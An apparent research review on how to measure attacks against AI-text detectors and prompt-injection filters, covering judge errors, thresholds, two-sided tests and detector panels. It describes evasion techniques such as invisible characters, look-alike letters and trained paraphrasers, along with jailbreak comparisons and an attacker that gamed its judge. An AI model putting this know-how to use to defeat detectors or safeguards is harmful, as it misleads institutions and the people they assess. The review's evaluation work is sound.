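When a learned attacker exploits its judge, f rises during training, because the failed attacks that are wrongly counted as successes become more common. Nasr and colleagues saw something similar when they attacked StruQ. Their attacker was rewarded according to how likely the model was to print a chosen phrase, and it learned to repeat a string many times, which made the model more likely to echo it. This raised the score only because language models tend to continue repetitions, which has little to do with the defence. An error rate measured on ordinary outputs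 can therefore be much too low for outputs from a trained attacker, so the tester should measure it on the trained attacker's outputs.

### Checking the judge

Checking only the reported successes by hand removes false positives but doesn't find successful attacks that were scored as failures. Appeals can find those but tend to leave the false positives, since participants have reason to contest a rejected attack but not one that was wrongly accepted.

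To estimate both kinds of error, people need to check a random sample of the rejected attempts as well as the accepted ones. Suppose an automated judge accepts 50 of 1,000 attempts. People read all 50 and find 40 real successes. They also read a random 100 of the 950 rejected attempts and find 2 successes, which suggests about 19 among all 950. The corrected estimate is 59 successes, or 5.9%. This estimate is imprecise because finding 2 successes in 100 is compatible with about 2 to 67 among all 950. The checkers also need a written definition of success, or they may disagree with each other as much as with the judge.

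A cheaper check is to score the same attacks with a second judge that played no part in training. If the attacker's success rate is 60% with the training judge and 15% with the second, the attacker has probably learned to exploit the first, although the second may just be stricter. Scoring the untrained attacker with both judges helps to distinguish these explanations, since a gap that grows during training points to exploitation. Agreement between the judges is reassuring only if they are likely to make different mistakes. Two language models trained on similar examples may count the same failed attack as a success, so a better second judge is a person or a program that checks for an actual result, such as a sent email.

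### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) have no sound basis. They treat an ASR as an estimate of the probability that an attack made under stated conditions achieves a goal drawn from a stated population. Changing the conditions, the goals or the definition of success changes that probability. Two rates may therefore differ because they estimate different probabilities, and a larger sample won't fix this. Even when both estimate the same probability, a poor judge or an unsuitable set of cases can bias one more than the other. They therefore say a sound comparison needs both conceptual coherence, meaning that the quantities are worth comparing, and measurement validity, meaning that they are measured accurately.

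Their main example is Generation Exploitation, a jailbreak that varies the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. Its designers reported a success rate of 89%, against 31% for the gradient method GCG. But Generation Exploitation chose the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while GCG got only one response after its optimisation. In a partial repeat on Llama 2 models, the success rate of a single response stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, while the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random. Much of the reported advantage could therefore come from having more tries.

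Chouldechova and colleagues repeated each of 160 plain requests 50 times against Llama 2, with no jailbreak, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% with about 50 tries. The two studies' judges were not identical, so the 5-point gap is approximate, but the result shows that a jailbreak given 50 tries needs to be compared with the plain request given 50 tries.

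Comparing success rates from different tests can also mislead readers about current models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes results from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. In OpenAI's tests of instructions hidden in other material, the average was 3.77%. On the Gray Swan benchmark that Schneier on Security quotes, attackers succeeded against Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time. That is 10 times the 2.0% rate for Opus 5 on the same benchmark with the same number of attempts. Comparing Opus 5's 2.0% with Sol's 0.05% on GPT-Red's direct attacks would instead make Sol look 40 times safer.

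The Gray Swan comparison is much better, but using one benchmark doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. CAISI found that attacks developed against robust models often worked on weaker ones, while the reverse was less likely. A benchmark whose attacks were mostly developed against weaker models would therefore make robust ones look safer than they are. A developer may also have trained one of the models on the benchmark. Conversely, testers can measure the same thing with different procedures, as they would have to with detectors for English and French essays.

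Success rates can sometimes be compared even when they cover different numbers of attempts. An attacker's success rate within 15 attempts can't be lower than its rate on the first attempt. If detector A misses 2% of essays within 15 attempts and detector B misses 5% on the first, A is better on those essays against that attacker, apart from sampling error. If A missed 5% within 15 attempts and B missed 2% on the first, the figures wouldn't show which was better.

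An imperfect judge can also be accurate enough to show a large difference between detectors. Suppose that, for every detector tested, the judge recognises at least 90% of real successes and wrongly counts at most 5% of failures as successes. A measured single-attempt success rate of 5% then means a true rate of at most 5.6%, and a measured 60% means a true rate of at least 57.9%. If the measured rates were 5% and 8%, the judge's errors alone could explain the difference.

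## Thresholds and false alarms in tests of detectors

A paraphrase passes the essay detector when its score falls below a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more paraphrases but also causes more false alarms, so an attack's success rate means little without the false positive rate (FPR) at the same threshold. The FPR depends on which human texts the tester used to set the threshold and whether she reset it after the attack.

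### Setting the threshold

A round number such as 0.5 is a poor threshold because the same score can mean different things on different detectors. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces some false positive rates from RAID, a public benchmark. GLTR, an early detector that measures how predictable each word is, wrongly flagged 99.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.05% at 0.95. Binoculars, which compares the text's predictability under two related language models, flagged none at 0.5. *Style as a Confound* applied 0.5 to all 13 of its detectors, and their false positive rates on manuscripts from before ChatGPT ranged from 0% to 100%. A detector with a rate of 100% may still rank AI texts above human ones and just need a higher threshold.

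Testers who fix the false positive rate have chosen different values. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, chose 1% and added that even this was probably too high for real use. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, chose 5%, but the rate for ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, stayed at or above 16.9% at every threshold they tried.

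A threshold that gives the intended FPR on one kind of text can miss it badly on another. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, studied the effect of length. Many detectors average a statistic over the text's tokens (words or pieces of words), and an average over few tokens varies more. Suppose a threshold gives an FPR of α on human texts of n₀ tokens, and the mean human score is the same at every length. On texts of n tokens, the FPR is then approximately

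1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. For α = 1%, z is 2.326, so texts a quarter as long have an FPR of 1 − Φ(1.163), or about 12%. In tests on real text, a Binoculars threshold set for 5% at 200 tokens flagged 29.4% of human passages of 10 tokens. For a detector that uses log-likelihood (the average log-probability a language model gives each token), the rate fell to 1.0%, because the mean human score dropped as the passages got shorter.

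The FPR also depends on the source of the text. Janga and Zhan used a single log-likelihood threshold across three sources, with 50-token passages. The average FPR was close to the intended 5%, but the rate was 13.2% on Wikipedia and 0.8% on news. *NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) guards against this by checking a detector's false alarms separately in each of eight sections, such as news, recipes and reviews.

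The number of human texts used to set a threshold limits how precisely it can match the target FPR. In Janga and Zhan's simulations with a target of 1%, thresholds set on 100 texts gave true FPRs from 0.02% to 3.71% in the middle 95% of draws. With 1,000 texts, the range was 0.52% to 1.78%. The tester should therefore measure and report the FPR on human texts not used to set the threshold, as *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) does. The texts used to set the threshold must also be free of AI writing. *IdeaLens* (2026) used a threshold meant to give an FPR of 1%, but its detector flagged only 0.01% of 10,000 web pages from 2019. The study's other human documents dated from 2024 to 2026 and probably included some AI writing, which may have raised the threshold.

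The threshold should normally stay fixed once the attack starts. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) sets one threshold per detector on validation data and keeps it for every later test, because a defender rarely has labelled examples of the texts it will face. A tester who refits the threshold to the attacked texts is measuring a defender who has already noticed the attack and collected examples of it. That can be useful, but it hides the damage done before anyone noticed. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, make this criticism of DetectRL, a 2024 benchmark that altered human texts but refitted the threshold for each condition, so it could not show a change in the FPR.

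### When AUROC rises and detection falls

AUROC doesn't solve these problems, even though it needs no threshold. It counts every pair of human and AI texts equally, while the threshold for a low FPR depends only on the few highest-scoring human texts.

Suppose 100 human essays score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and the threshold is 99.5, which gives an FPR of 1%. Half of the AI essays score 120 and the other half score 50.5. The first half outscore every human essay and the second half outscore 50 of the 100, so the AUROC is 0.75. Only the first half are above the threshold, so the detector catches 50% of the AI essays. After an attack, every AI essay scores 95.5. Each now outscores 95 human essays, so the AUROC rises to 0.95, but all of them are below the threshold and the detector catches none.

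Shill and Nandi found real cases of this. They tested nine publicly available detectors: seven that compute statistics from a language model's predictions and two trained classifiers. They used 1,440 human and 720 machine texts from each of RAID and DetectRL. They took 11 kinds of alteration from RAID and six from DetectRL, and added a seventh to the DetectRL set. This gave 162 pairs of detector and attack, 99 for RAID and 63 for DetectRL. The alterations included paraphrases, synonyms, extra spaces and invisible characters. None was optimised against these detectors, so the study is better evidence about how to score attacks than about how much damage a determined attacker could do.

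Each detector's threshold was the 99th percentile of its scores on half of the clean human texts, and the other half was used to check it. Across the nine detectors, these thresholds flagged 1.1% of the held-out human texts from RAID and 0.9% from DetectRL, close to the intended 1%.

They paraphrased RAID's machine texts with DIPPER, a program built by Krishna and colleagues. Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935, but its TPR at 1% FPR fell from 0.74 to 0.68, and both changes were statistically significant. The paraphrases had more uniform scores than the originals, much as in the invented example. AUROC rose for five of the nine detectors, while all nine caught fewer texts. On DetectRL, however, five detectors caught more of the DIPPER paraphrases than of the originals, so the fall in detection may be specific to RAID. In the most extreme case, invisible characters raised the AUROC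 of RADAR, a trained classifier, from 0.87 to 0.96 on RAID and cut its TPR from 0.24 to zero.

### Altering the human texts too

Most tests of detectors are one-sided, meaning that the tester alters the machine texts and compares them with untouched human ones. In a two-sided test, she makes the same alteration to both. Let S be the detector's score, H and M random human and machine texts, and Hₐ and Mₐ random texts from the same two groups after alteration a. The two versions of AUROC are

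AUROC₁(a) = P[S(Mₐ) > S(H)]

AUROC₂(a) = P[S(Mₐ) > S(Hₐ)].

In the one-sided test, AUROC rose for 39 of the 162 pairs, as if the attack had helped the detector. The rise was significant for 31 of them, when chance alone would produce about four. In the two-sided test, no pair had a significant rise. According to the detailed results, 29 of the 31 significant rises became significant falls, and the other two became falls that were not significant.

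On RAID's clean texts, the log-likelihood detector had an AUROC of 0.752. When Shill and Nandi inserted invisible "zero-width" characters throughout the machine texts, the one-sided AUROC was 0.996, which looks like almost perfect detection. When the human texts contained the same characters as well, the AUROC was 0.576, not far above chance. The detector was responding to the characters, regardless of who wrote the text. At the threshold that flagged 1% of clean human texts, it flagged 98% of the altered human texts (95% interval 87% to 100%).

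Shill and Nandi measure these shifts in units of the original gap between the average human and machine scores. In their example, the invisible characters raised human scores by 2.3 units and machine scores by 1.4, narrowing the gap from 1 unit to 0.1.

A program that strips invisible characters restored 97% of the texts exactly, and the log-likelihood detector's FPR returned to 1.0% with the threshold unchanged. The other detectors also recovered. Reports of such attacks should therefore state whether the detector cleans its input. Cleaning cannot reverse synonym substitutions, however, and it can cause false alarms. When Shill and Nandi replaced look-alike letters using Unicode's full list, four of the nine detectors flagged more unattacked human texts, whereas a short list of 47 replacements caused no increase.

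Cui and colleagues' results seem to contradict part of this. They also tested Binoculars on RAID texts with invisible characters, but its detection rate fell from 75.5% to 2.0%, whereas Shill and Nandi measured a rise from 74% to 80%. The difference probably comes from the threshold. Binoculars gives machine text a low ratio and flags any text whose ratio is below a cut-off. Cui and colleagues allowed an FPR of only 0.1%, which put the cut-off at about 0.80. Shill and Nandi allowed 1%, which put it at 0.869. The altered machine texts in Cui and colleagues' test averaged about 0.85, so the detector would miss a typical one at the first cut-off but flag it at the second.

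### How many flags are correct

An attack on machine-written texts can make a detector's flags less reliable even if the detector treats human texts exactly as before. The table applies Binoculars' rates from Shill and Nandi's RAID tests, with a false positive rate of 1% on clean human texts, to a set of 1,000 texts, 100 of them machine-written.

| Alteration | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
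|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 9 | 89% |
| Synonyms in the machine texts | 30 | 9 | 77% |
| Invisible characters in 5% of the human texts | 74 | 36 | 67% |
| Invisible characters in every text | 80 | 558 | 13% |

Synonyms cut the TPR from 0.74 to 0.30. The same nine human writers face a false accusation, but they now make up nearly a quarter of everyone accused. Invisible characters do far more harm to the innocent, because Binoculars flags 62% of the human texts that contain them. The third row assumes that only a few human writers are affected. If q is the share of human texts with the alteration, the overall FPR is

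(1 − q) × (FPR on clean texts) + q × (FPR on altered texts).

When q is 5%, this is about 4%, four times the intended rate. The two-sided AUROC corresponds to q = 100%, and the one-sided AUROC to q = 0.

### When a two-sided test is the right one

The two-sided test is appropriate when harmless texts undergo the change in practice. Honest students correct their grammar, reformat their essays and paste in passages that contain invisible characters. They rarely submit essays with invisible characters throughout, so the 98% FPR is probably much higher than a university would see, although a smaller number of these characters could still matter.

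*Style as a Confound* has the advantage of using real edits, which professional editors made to researchers' manuscripts. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, editing raised the false positive rate of the detector Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%. The study included no machine-written texts edited in the same way, so it doesn't show how such editing affects the detection of machine text. One of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

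The two-sided test can be misleading for a change that only an attacker would make. On RAID, replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut the log-likelihood detector's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.51 in the one-sided test, but only to 0.73 in the two-sided test, where the synonyms also made the human texts look more human and so largely preserved the order of the scores. Honest students don't run their essays through a synonym program, so a detector has to distinguish a cheat's altered essay from their unaltered ones. The one-sided result is therefore the relevant one, and it shows that the attack reduced the detector almost to chance. The same usually applies to a paraphraser trained to evade detection, such as StealthRL, unless honest students start using humanizers for fear of being falsely flagged.

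Paraphrasing also makes it unclear how to label human text. Binoculars flagged 14% of the human texts from RAID that DIPPER had paraphrased. Shill and Nandi count these as false alarms, since a person wrote the originals. A university that forbids AI rewriting might count them as correct flags. The tester has to decide how to count them before labelling the texts, based on the rule the detector is meant to enforce.

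Reporting the rates separately avoids having to choose one test for every reader. If a paper gives the TPR on altered machine texts, the FPR on clean human texts and the FPR on altered human texts, all at the same threshold, a university can work out its error rates from its own estimate of q.

### Filters for language models

A filter on requests to a chatbot has the same trade-off, since one that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested two filters trained to recognise prompt injections. Deepset's filter caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless inputs. Protect AI's flagged only 4.2% of harmless inputs but caught only 8% of the injections hidden in other material. Detection rates alone would favour Deepset's filter, even though it flags too many harmless inputs to be usable.

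Some filters have no visible threshold but can still be made stricter. *When Benchmarks Lie* also used a language model as a filter and tried four wordings of its instructions. Depending on the wording, the filter caught from 11% of hidden injections (at an FPR of 1.4%) to 93% (at an FPR of 18.9%). Rewording the instructions in effect moved the threshold, so comparing this filter with another requires holding the FPR fixed. At an FPR of 3.5%, the language model caught 46.0% of hidden injections, while the study's own detector caught 68.2%.

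The choice of harmless requests matters as much here as the choice of human essays. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a filter called Llama Guard blocked 1.37% of ordinary requests and 2.20% of requests designed to provoke needless refusals. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the Granite filter flagged 1.77% of harmless prompts containing one word typical of prompt injections and 10.62% of those containing three (2 and 12 prompts out of 113). Such prompts serve the same purpose as the altered human texts in a two-sided test, because they share features with attacks but come from people who mean no harm. For example, an employee may well write "please ignore my last email" to a colleague whose AI agent reads the inbox.

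Testers must also decide what counts as blocking. *DoubtProbe* (2026), a defence against jailbreaks, counts a false positive only when the complete system refuses a harmless request, so a cautious answer that still helps the user is not an error. For an agent, the share of ordinary tasks it completes may be a better measure, since an interrupted task can fail without a refusal. In Nasr and colleagues' tests of PIGuard, the agent completed far fewer tasks with the filter than without it.

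As with essays, the share of blocked requests that are really attacks depends on how common attacks are. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, and a filter caught every attack but had Llama Guard's false positive rate across the two sets (1.83%), about 95% of the requests it blocked would not be attacks.

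## What a fixed panel of detectors can and cannot show

Researchers can't test an attack against every detector a university might use, so they choose a detector panel, a set of detectors that all score the same attacked texts, and usually report an average across it. The panel is fixed, so its detectors do not change in response to the attack. This means the test needs few resources, but readers can easily mistake a high average success rate for proof that nobody can detect AI text any more.

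### StealthRL's two panels

Ranganath and Ramesh have published results for their paraphraser, StealthRL, on two different panels of detectors. They trained it on AI texts from MAGE, a benchmark of human and AI writing that includes essays, answers to questions and stories. They rewarded it mainly for lowering the scores of two detectors, and a little for staying close to the original meaning. One, RoBERTa, is a classifier that OpenAI trained to recognise text from GPT-2, a model released in 2019. The other, Fast-DetectGPT, uses a language model to check whether a text's words are more predictable than the likely alternatives.

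The first version of the paper tested the attack on these two and on Binoculars, which StealthRL had not trained against. Across the three detectors, the mean TPR at 1% FPR was 0.001, so the average attack success rate (ASR) was 99.9%. A later version added MAGE, a classifier trained on the benchmark of the same name. The mean TPR rose to 0.024 and the ASR fell to 97.6%.

The later version changed the panel and also used more texts. It used 14,656 AI texts and set its thresholds on 15,310 human texts, up from 1,000 of each in the first version. The listed training settings stayed the same. This table gives the share of AI texts that each detector caught at 1% FPR in the later version.

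| Detector | No attack | Plain paraphrase | Look-alike letters | StealthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 20.3% | 11.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 38.8% | 14.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| MAGE | 84.3% | 72.0% | 13.6% | 8.9% |
| Mean | 45.0% | 28.4% | 3.4% | 2.4% |

The larger test made almost no difference to StealthRL's results on the original three detectors, which caught between 0% and 0.2% of its paraphrases in both versions. MAGE caught 8.9%, which is 94% of the sum of the detectors' rates in the later version. Without MAGE, the mean TPR would be 0.2%. The results for plain paraphrasing changed more. Binoculars caught 3.9% of those paraphrases in the first version and 15.8% in the later one, but it caught slightly fewer unaltered texts in the later version. A lower threshold can't explain both changes, so the plain paraphrases were probably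 different.

Shill and Nandi cited the old figure in October 2026, giving StealthRL's mean TPR as 0.001 to show that a paraphraser built for evasion still defeats detectors. The newer figure also supports their point, but someone who read only their citation would expect a detector to catch 1 paraphrase in 1,000, when one of the detectors tested caught 89 in 1,000.

### What the attack added

Ranganath and Ramesh count every AI text that a detector misses as a success, including those it would have missed without an attack. By this measure, submitting the original texts unaltered would succeed 55.0% of the time on average across their panel, and 79.7% of the time against RoBERTa. StealthRL gets 99.8% of its paraphrases past RoBERTa, but RoBERTa would have missed most of those texts without paraphrasing.

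Adding MAGE to the panel lowered StealthRL's headline success rate, but MAGE gives much better evidence of what the attack can do than the other three detectors, because only MAGE caught most AI texts before the attack. Its detection rate fell from 84.3% to 8.9%. Even if every paraphrase it still caught came from a text it had caught before, 89% of the texts it used to catch now passed.

A much simpler attack, which replaces some letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, did nearly as well without any training or detector queries. Its average success rate was 96.6%, one point below StealthRL's, so the panel's average is hardly enough to distinguish a trained attacker from a short program.

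The near tie reflects a weakness in the panel as well as a limit of the learned attack. When Shill and Nandi used their short list of replacements to clean look-alike letters out of RAID texts, the nine detectors they tested recovered to between 86% and 104% of their usual detection rates. The same cleaning has no effect on a paraphrase, so a panel that cleaned its inputs would probably show a much larger gap between the two attacks.

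StealthRL's paraphrases also lose much of the meaning. On a test of entailment, which checks whether one text follows logically from another, they scored 0.316, compared with 0.967 for plain paraphrases. Embedding similarity showed a smaller gap, at about 0.90 for StealthRL and 0.96 for plain paraphrases in the first version.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, help explain this difference. They took sentences in which one person does something to another and swapped the two people. Embedding similarity, computed with a different model from StealthRL's, fell by only 0.5%, while BERTScore, which matches the texts word by word, fell by 6.1%. The two scales differ, so these drops are not directly comparable, but a similarity score that hardly changes when the winner and loser of a match are swapped is a weak check on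 meaning. Wang and colleagues also ran StealthRL themselves, and a language model judge rated how well its paraphrases kept the meaning at 2.94 out of 5, compared with 4.96 for plain paraphrases. In their printed example, StealthRL kept only the first sentence of a short news item about a rower.

The way the attacker was chosen is another reason for caution. Ranganath and Ramesh compared several trained versions on 1,000 AI texts, using RoBERTa, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. The selected version's paraphrases had an embedding similarity of 0.973, and the detectors caught 5.0% of them. In another small test of the selected attacker, the similarity was about 0.90 and the detectors caught 0.3%. The researchers warn that these preliminary results aren't directly comparable with the main ones, but the gap is large enough to raise doubt about whether both sets of figures come from the same attacker.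 The high similarity in the selection test is therefore poor evidence that the final attacker also preserved meaning.

### A mean that describes no real system

The average success rate over a panel is a student's chance of evading detection if the university picked one of the four detectors at random for each essay, which is unlikely. A university that used only MAGE would miss 91.1% of StealthRL's paraphrases, and one that used only RoBERTa would miss 99.8%.

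A university could also run all four detectors and flag an essay if any one of them flags it. The published rates give only a range for how many paraphrases this would catch, because they don't show how often the detectors flag the same ones. The combined system catches 8.9% if the three weaker detectors flag only paraphrases that MAGE also flags, and 9.5% (8.9% + 0.2% + 0.2% + 0.2%) if no two detectors flag the same paraphrase. Between 90.5% and 91.1% of paraphrases therefore pass all four. By the same reasoning, the combined system's FPR is between 1% and 4%, depending on how much the false alarms overlap.

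| Attack | Average success rate | Passes all four detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | at most 15.7% |
| Plain paraphrase | 71.6% | at most 28.0% |
| Look-alike letters | 96.6% | 86.3% to 86.4% |
| StealthRL | 97.6% | 90.5% to 91.1% |

Plain paraphrasing has an average success rate of 71.6%, but a student who faces all four detectors has at most a 28.0% chance of passing them all. The average also understates how much StealthRL helps that student. Compared with submitting the original text, StealthRL raises the average success rate by 43 points, but it raises the share passing all four detectors by at least 75 points.

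If the university flags an essay only when two detectors agree, StealthRL evades detection even more often. At least one of the three weaker detectors must catch a paraphrase for it to be flagged twice, so the system would catch at most 0.6% of them. The FPR would also fall, to no more than 2%. Testers can't calculate the exact rates from a table of averages, but they already have every detector's score for every text, so they can count the flagged texts with little extra work.

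The same count should include whether paraphrases keep the original meaning. If the entailment scores are read as the share that do, the figures are 31.6% for StealthRL and 96.7% for plain paraphrasing. Between 22.1% and 31.6% of StealthRL's paraphrases would then both keep the meaning and pass all four detectors, compared with between 0% and 28.0% of plain paraphrases. These ranges overlap, so on this reading the published averages do not show which method would get more essays past the combined system with their meaning intact, even though the methods' average success rates differ by 26 points.

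The averages also depend on how the tester set up each detector. RoBERTa was built for the output of a model from 2019. Ranganath and Ramesh ran Binoculars on two GPT-2 models, while Shill and Nandi ran it on a pair of seven-billion-parameter models. Shill and Nandi also tested Fast-DetectGPT with three underlying models on the same RAID texts. It caught 38% of the AI texts with GPT-2, 58% with a larger GPT-2 and 69% with GPT-Neo, which is larger again. An attack that swaps in look-alike letters raised its AUROC by 0.230 with the smallest model and lowered it by 0.304 with GPT-Neo.

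A detector can be less safe for a university to use when it runs on a bigger model. Shill and Nandi also ran Fast-DetectGPT on the seven-billion-parameter pair of models that its designers recommend. With that pair, it separated clean texts better than with GPT-Neo, but it flagged 99.9% of human texts containing invisible characters, compared with 2% with GPT-Neo. A panel result for "Fast-DetectGPT" or "Binoculars" therefore may not carry over to another configuration with the same name.

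### From one panel to detectors in general

Readers can take a high success rate on a panel as support for three claims. The narrowest is that the attacker beats the detectors it trained against. A broader claim is that it also beats particular held-out detectors, which the researchers did not use to train or select the attacker. The broadest is that it beats detectors in general.

StealthRL clearly beats the detectors it trained against, since RoBERTa and Fast-DetectGPT each caught only 0.2% of its paraphrases. The evidence that it transfers to other detectors is narrower, because MAGE is the only detector that played no part in developing the attack. Ranganath and Ramesh describe both Binoculars and MAGE as held out because neither supplied rewards during training, but they used Binoculars as one of three detectors to choose between trained versions. This probably had a small effect, since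 they compared only a few versions.

Binoculars is also closely related to Fast-DetectGPT. Both work from the probabilities that language models give to a text's words, so an attacker that learns to make its words less predictable is likely to fool both. Wang and colleagues ran ten paraphrasers, including several versions of their own, against both detectors on the MAGE benchmark. For nine of the ten, the two detectors' miss rates differed by no more than one percentage point, so counting them as two independent successes for a paraphraser would be close to counting one success twice. The two detectors can still provide separate evidence about other attacks. When the attack was look-alike letters, Binoculars missed 20% of the texts and Fast-DetectGPT missed 99%.

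The confidence intervals also do not account for the choice of detectors. The 95% interval for MAGE's detection rate under StealthRL's attack, 8.4% to 9.3%, accounts only for the choice of texts. The four detectors are not a random sample of all detectors, so an interval around their average cannot show how well the attack would work against a fifth.

In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) tested transfer on a wider panel of eight detectors. Their attack requires no training. A language model paraphrases the text, and at each step the attack selects, from the most likely next words, the one that makes the text score as most human on a "guidance" detector. They repeated the attack with four different guidance detectors. The table shows the share of AI texts that each of six of the eight detectors caught at 1% FPR, for three of the four guidance detectors.

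| Detector | No attack | Plain paraphrase | Guided by RoBERTa-Large | Guided by MAGE | Guided by RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 16.3% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| MAGE | 76.8% | 61.6% | 14.2% | 4.5% | 20.1% |
| RADAR | 12.4% | 14.0% | 4.4% | 7.4% | 3.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 32.3% | 32.6% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| GLTR | 17.4% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Unigram watermark | 99.9% | 60.9% | 29.4% | 34.4% | 29.1% |

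The attack clearly transferred, but unevenly. Every guided version reduced every detection rate, including that of a watermark, which works on a completely different principle. Detectors that had caught few AI texts before the attack caught almost none after it. MAGE, however, caught three to four times as many paraphrases when one of the other detectors guided the attack as when MAGE did. The Unigram watermark still caught about a third of the paraphrases.

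Cheng and colleagues summarise their results as an average relative drop in detection rate, which is 87.9% when RoBERTa-Large guides the attack. That average includes RoBERTa-Large itself and the smaller RoBERTa-Base, and without them it is about 84%. Relative drops can also make very different detectors look alike. RADAR's detection rate fell by about 65% and the Unigram watermark's by about 71%, but before the attack RADAR had missed seven-eighths of the AI texts and the watermark almost none. The watermark was still the most effective of the eight detectors after the attack.

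This attack also performed much better in its designers' tests than in later comparisons. Ranganath and Ramesh compared StealthRL with a simplified version of the attack, a search over four paraphrases guided by RoBERTa. MAGE detected 66.6% of that version's paraphrases, compared with 14.2% when Cheng and colleagues used RoBERTa-Large to guide every word. The test samples differed, but both studies drew them from the same benchmark and used a 1% FPR. StealthRL's lead over the simplified version is therefore weak evidence of how StealthRL would compare with the original.

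### Why attacks transfer, and when they don't

Cheng and colleagues suggest that good detectors all learn roughly the same picture of human writing, because they need to avoid false alarms. If that is right, a paraphrase that fools one good detector by moving closer to this picture will also fool the others, and fooling a few good detectors would be evidence that an attack can fool many more.

StealthRL brought AUROC down to 0.055 for Binoculars and 0.089 for Fast-DetectGPT, far below the roughly 0.5 expected if its paraphrases merely resembled human text. More than nine times out of ten, these detectors scored a random human text as more machine-like than a random StealthRL paraphrase. The word-by-word attack, guided by MAGE, also went below 0.5, with an AUROC of 0.301 on Fast-DetectGPT. The paraphrases had moved past human writing in whatever these detectors measure, which suggests that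 the detectors share a narrow weakness. A detector that measures something else might not have it.

Wang and colleagues test this more directly in the same paper, published in June 2026. Their attacker, DEPO, is a paraphraser trained against one detector at a time and required to keep its average BERTScore above 0.85. During training, the weight on meaning automatically rises when the average is below 0.85 and falls when it is above. After training against MAGE, DEPO raised MAGE's miss rate from 1% to 73%. It also raised the miss rate from 47% to 92% for Binoculars and from 53% to 91% for Fast-DetectGPT, but only from 32% to 58% for RoBERTa and from 28% to 36% for RADAR. RADAR's designers had trained it against a paraphraser, which may be why it resisted better.

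These miss rates aren't comparable with StealthRL's. Wang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for the trained classifiers. For Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, they used the threshold that gave the largest difference between TPR and FPR on a sample of texts. MAGE missed 3% of plain paraphrases at a threshold of 0.5, but 28% at a threshold set for 1% FPR.

Wang and colleagues trained a second version of DEPO, with the same design, against RADAR, using texts from RAID. On RAID texts, MAGE missed 86% of the first version's paraphrases but only 19% of the second's. RADAR missed 65% of the first version's and 95% of the second's, but part of that increase comes from the test sample, since RADAR missed 10% of the unaltered texts in one sample and 44% in the other. The researchers conclude that the detector used for training largely determines which detectors an attack works best against. An attack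 will therefore tend to look stronger than it is when the panel includes the detector it was trained against.

The same study shows that StealthRL's results might have looked quite different with another panel. On the MAGE benchmark, with a threshold of 0.5, RADAR missed 28% of unaltered AI texts but only 1% of StealthRL's paraphrases, so paraphrasing made the texts easier to detect. The same happened on one set of RAID texts with the threshold set for 1% FPR, where RADAR caught 36.9% of the originals and 66.3% of the paraphrases. If RADAR caught the same share of paraphrases of the texts that Ranganath and Ramesh used, adding it to their panel would raise the mean TPR from 0.024 to about 0.15, and no more than 33.7% of paraphrases would pass all five detectors.

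RADAR does not reliably detect StealthRL's paraphrases either. On academic peer reviews, its miss rate rose from 10% for the originals to 43% for the paraphrases, and on a second set of RAID texts it rose from 10% to 22%. So even for a single detector, whether the attack raises or lowers the miss rate depends on the kind of text. These results rule out the claim that StealthRL evades detectors in general, but they do not show how many it would evade. None of the three studies tested a commercial detector such as GPTZero or Pangram, which universities are more likely to buy than these research systems.

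### How panels go out of date

A published success rate also applies only to the detectors as they were when tested. Ranganath and Ramesh have released StealthRL's code and trained model, so any defender can generate unlimited paraphrases with it and train a detector to recognise them. None of the three studies measured how well its attack worked against detectors trained on its output.

A defender might be able to respond without retraining the detector. Binoculars normally flags a text only when its score is too machine-like, but StealthRL's paraphrases tend to score as more human than human writing does. A defender who noticed this could also flag texts at the other extreme. If she reversed the direction of the scores, an AUROC of 0.055 would become 0.945. That doesn't show how many paraphrases she could catch at 1% FPR, and human writing with unusual wording might cause more false alarms.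 But the scores still contain information she could use, so a detection rate of 0.2% shows only that the usual rule fails.

A detector trained for a particular kind of text may also be harder to evade. Wang and colleagues trained one on peer reviews from a machine-learning conference between 2017 and 2019 and tested it on reviews from 2020 to 2022. DEPO's paraphrases raised its miss rate from 3% to 41% at a threshold of 0.5, but its AUROC stayed at about 0.99, so a different threshold would probably catch many of those it missed. On the same reviews, the general-purpose MAGE detector missed 94%. The specialist detector had never trained on DEPO's output, so a defender who knew about the attack might build a better one, but an attacker could then train against that one.

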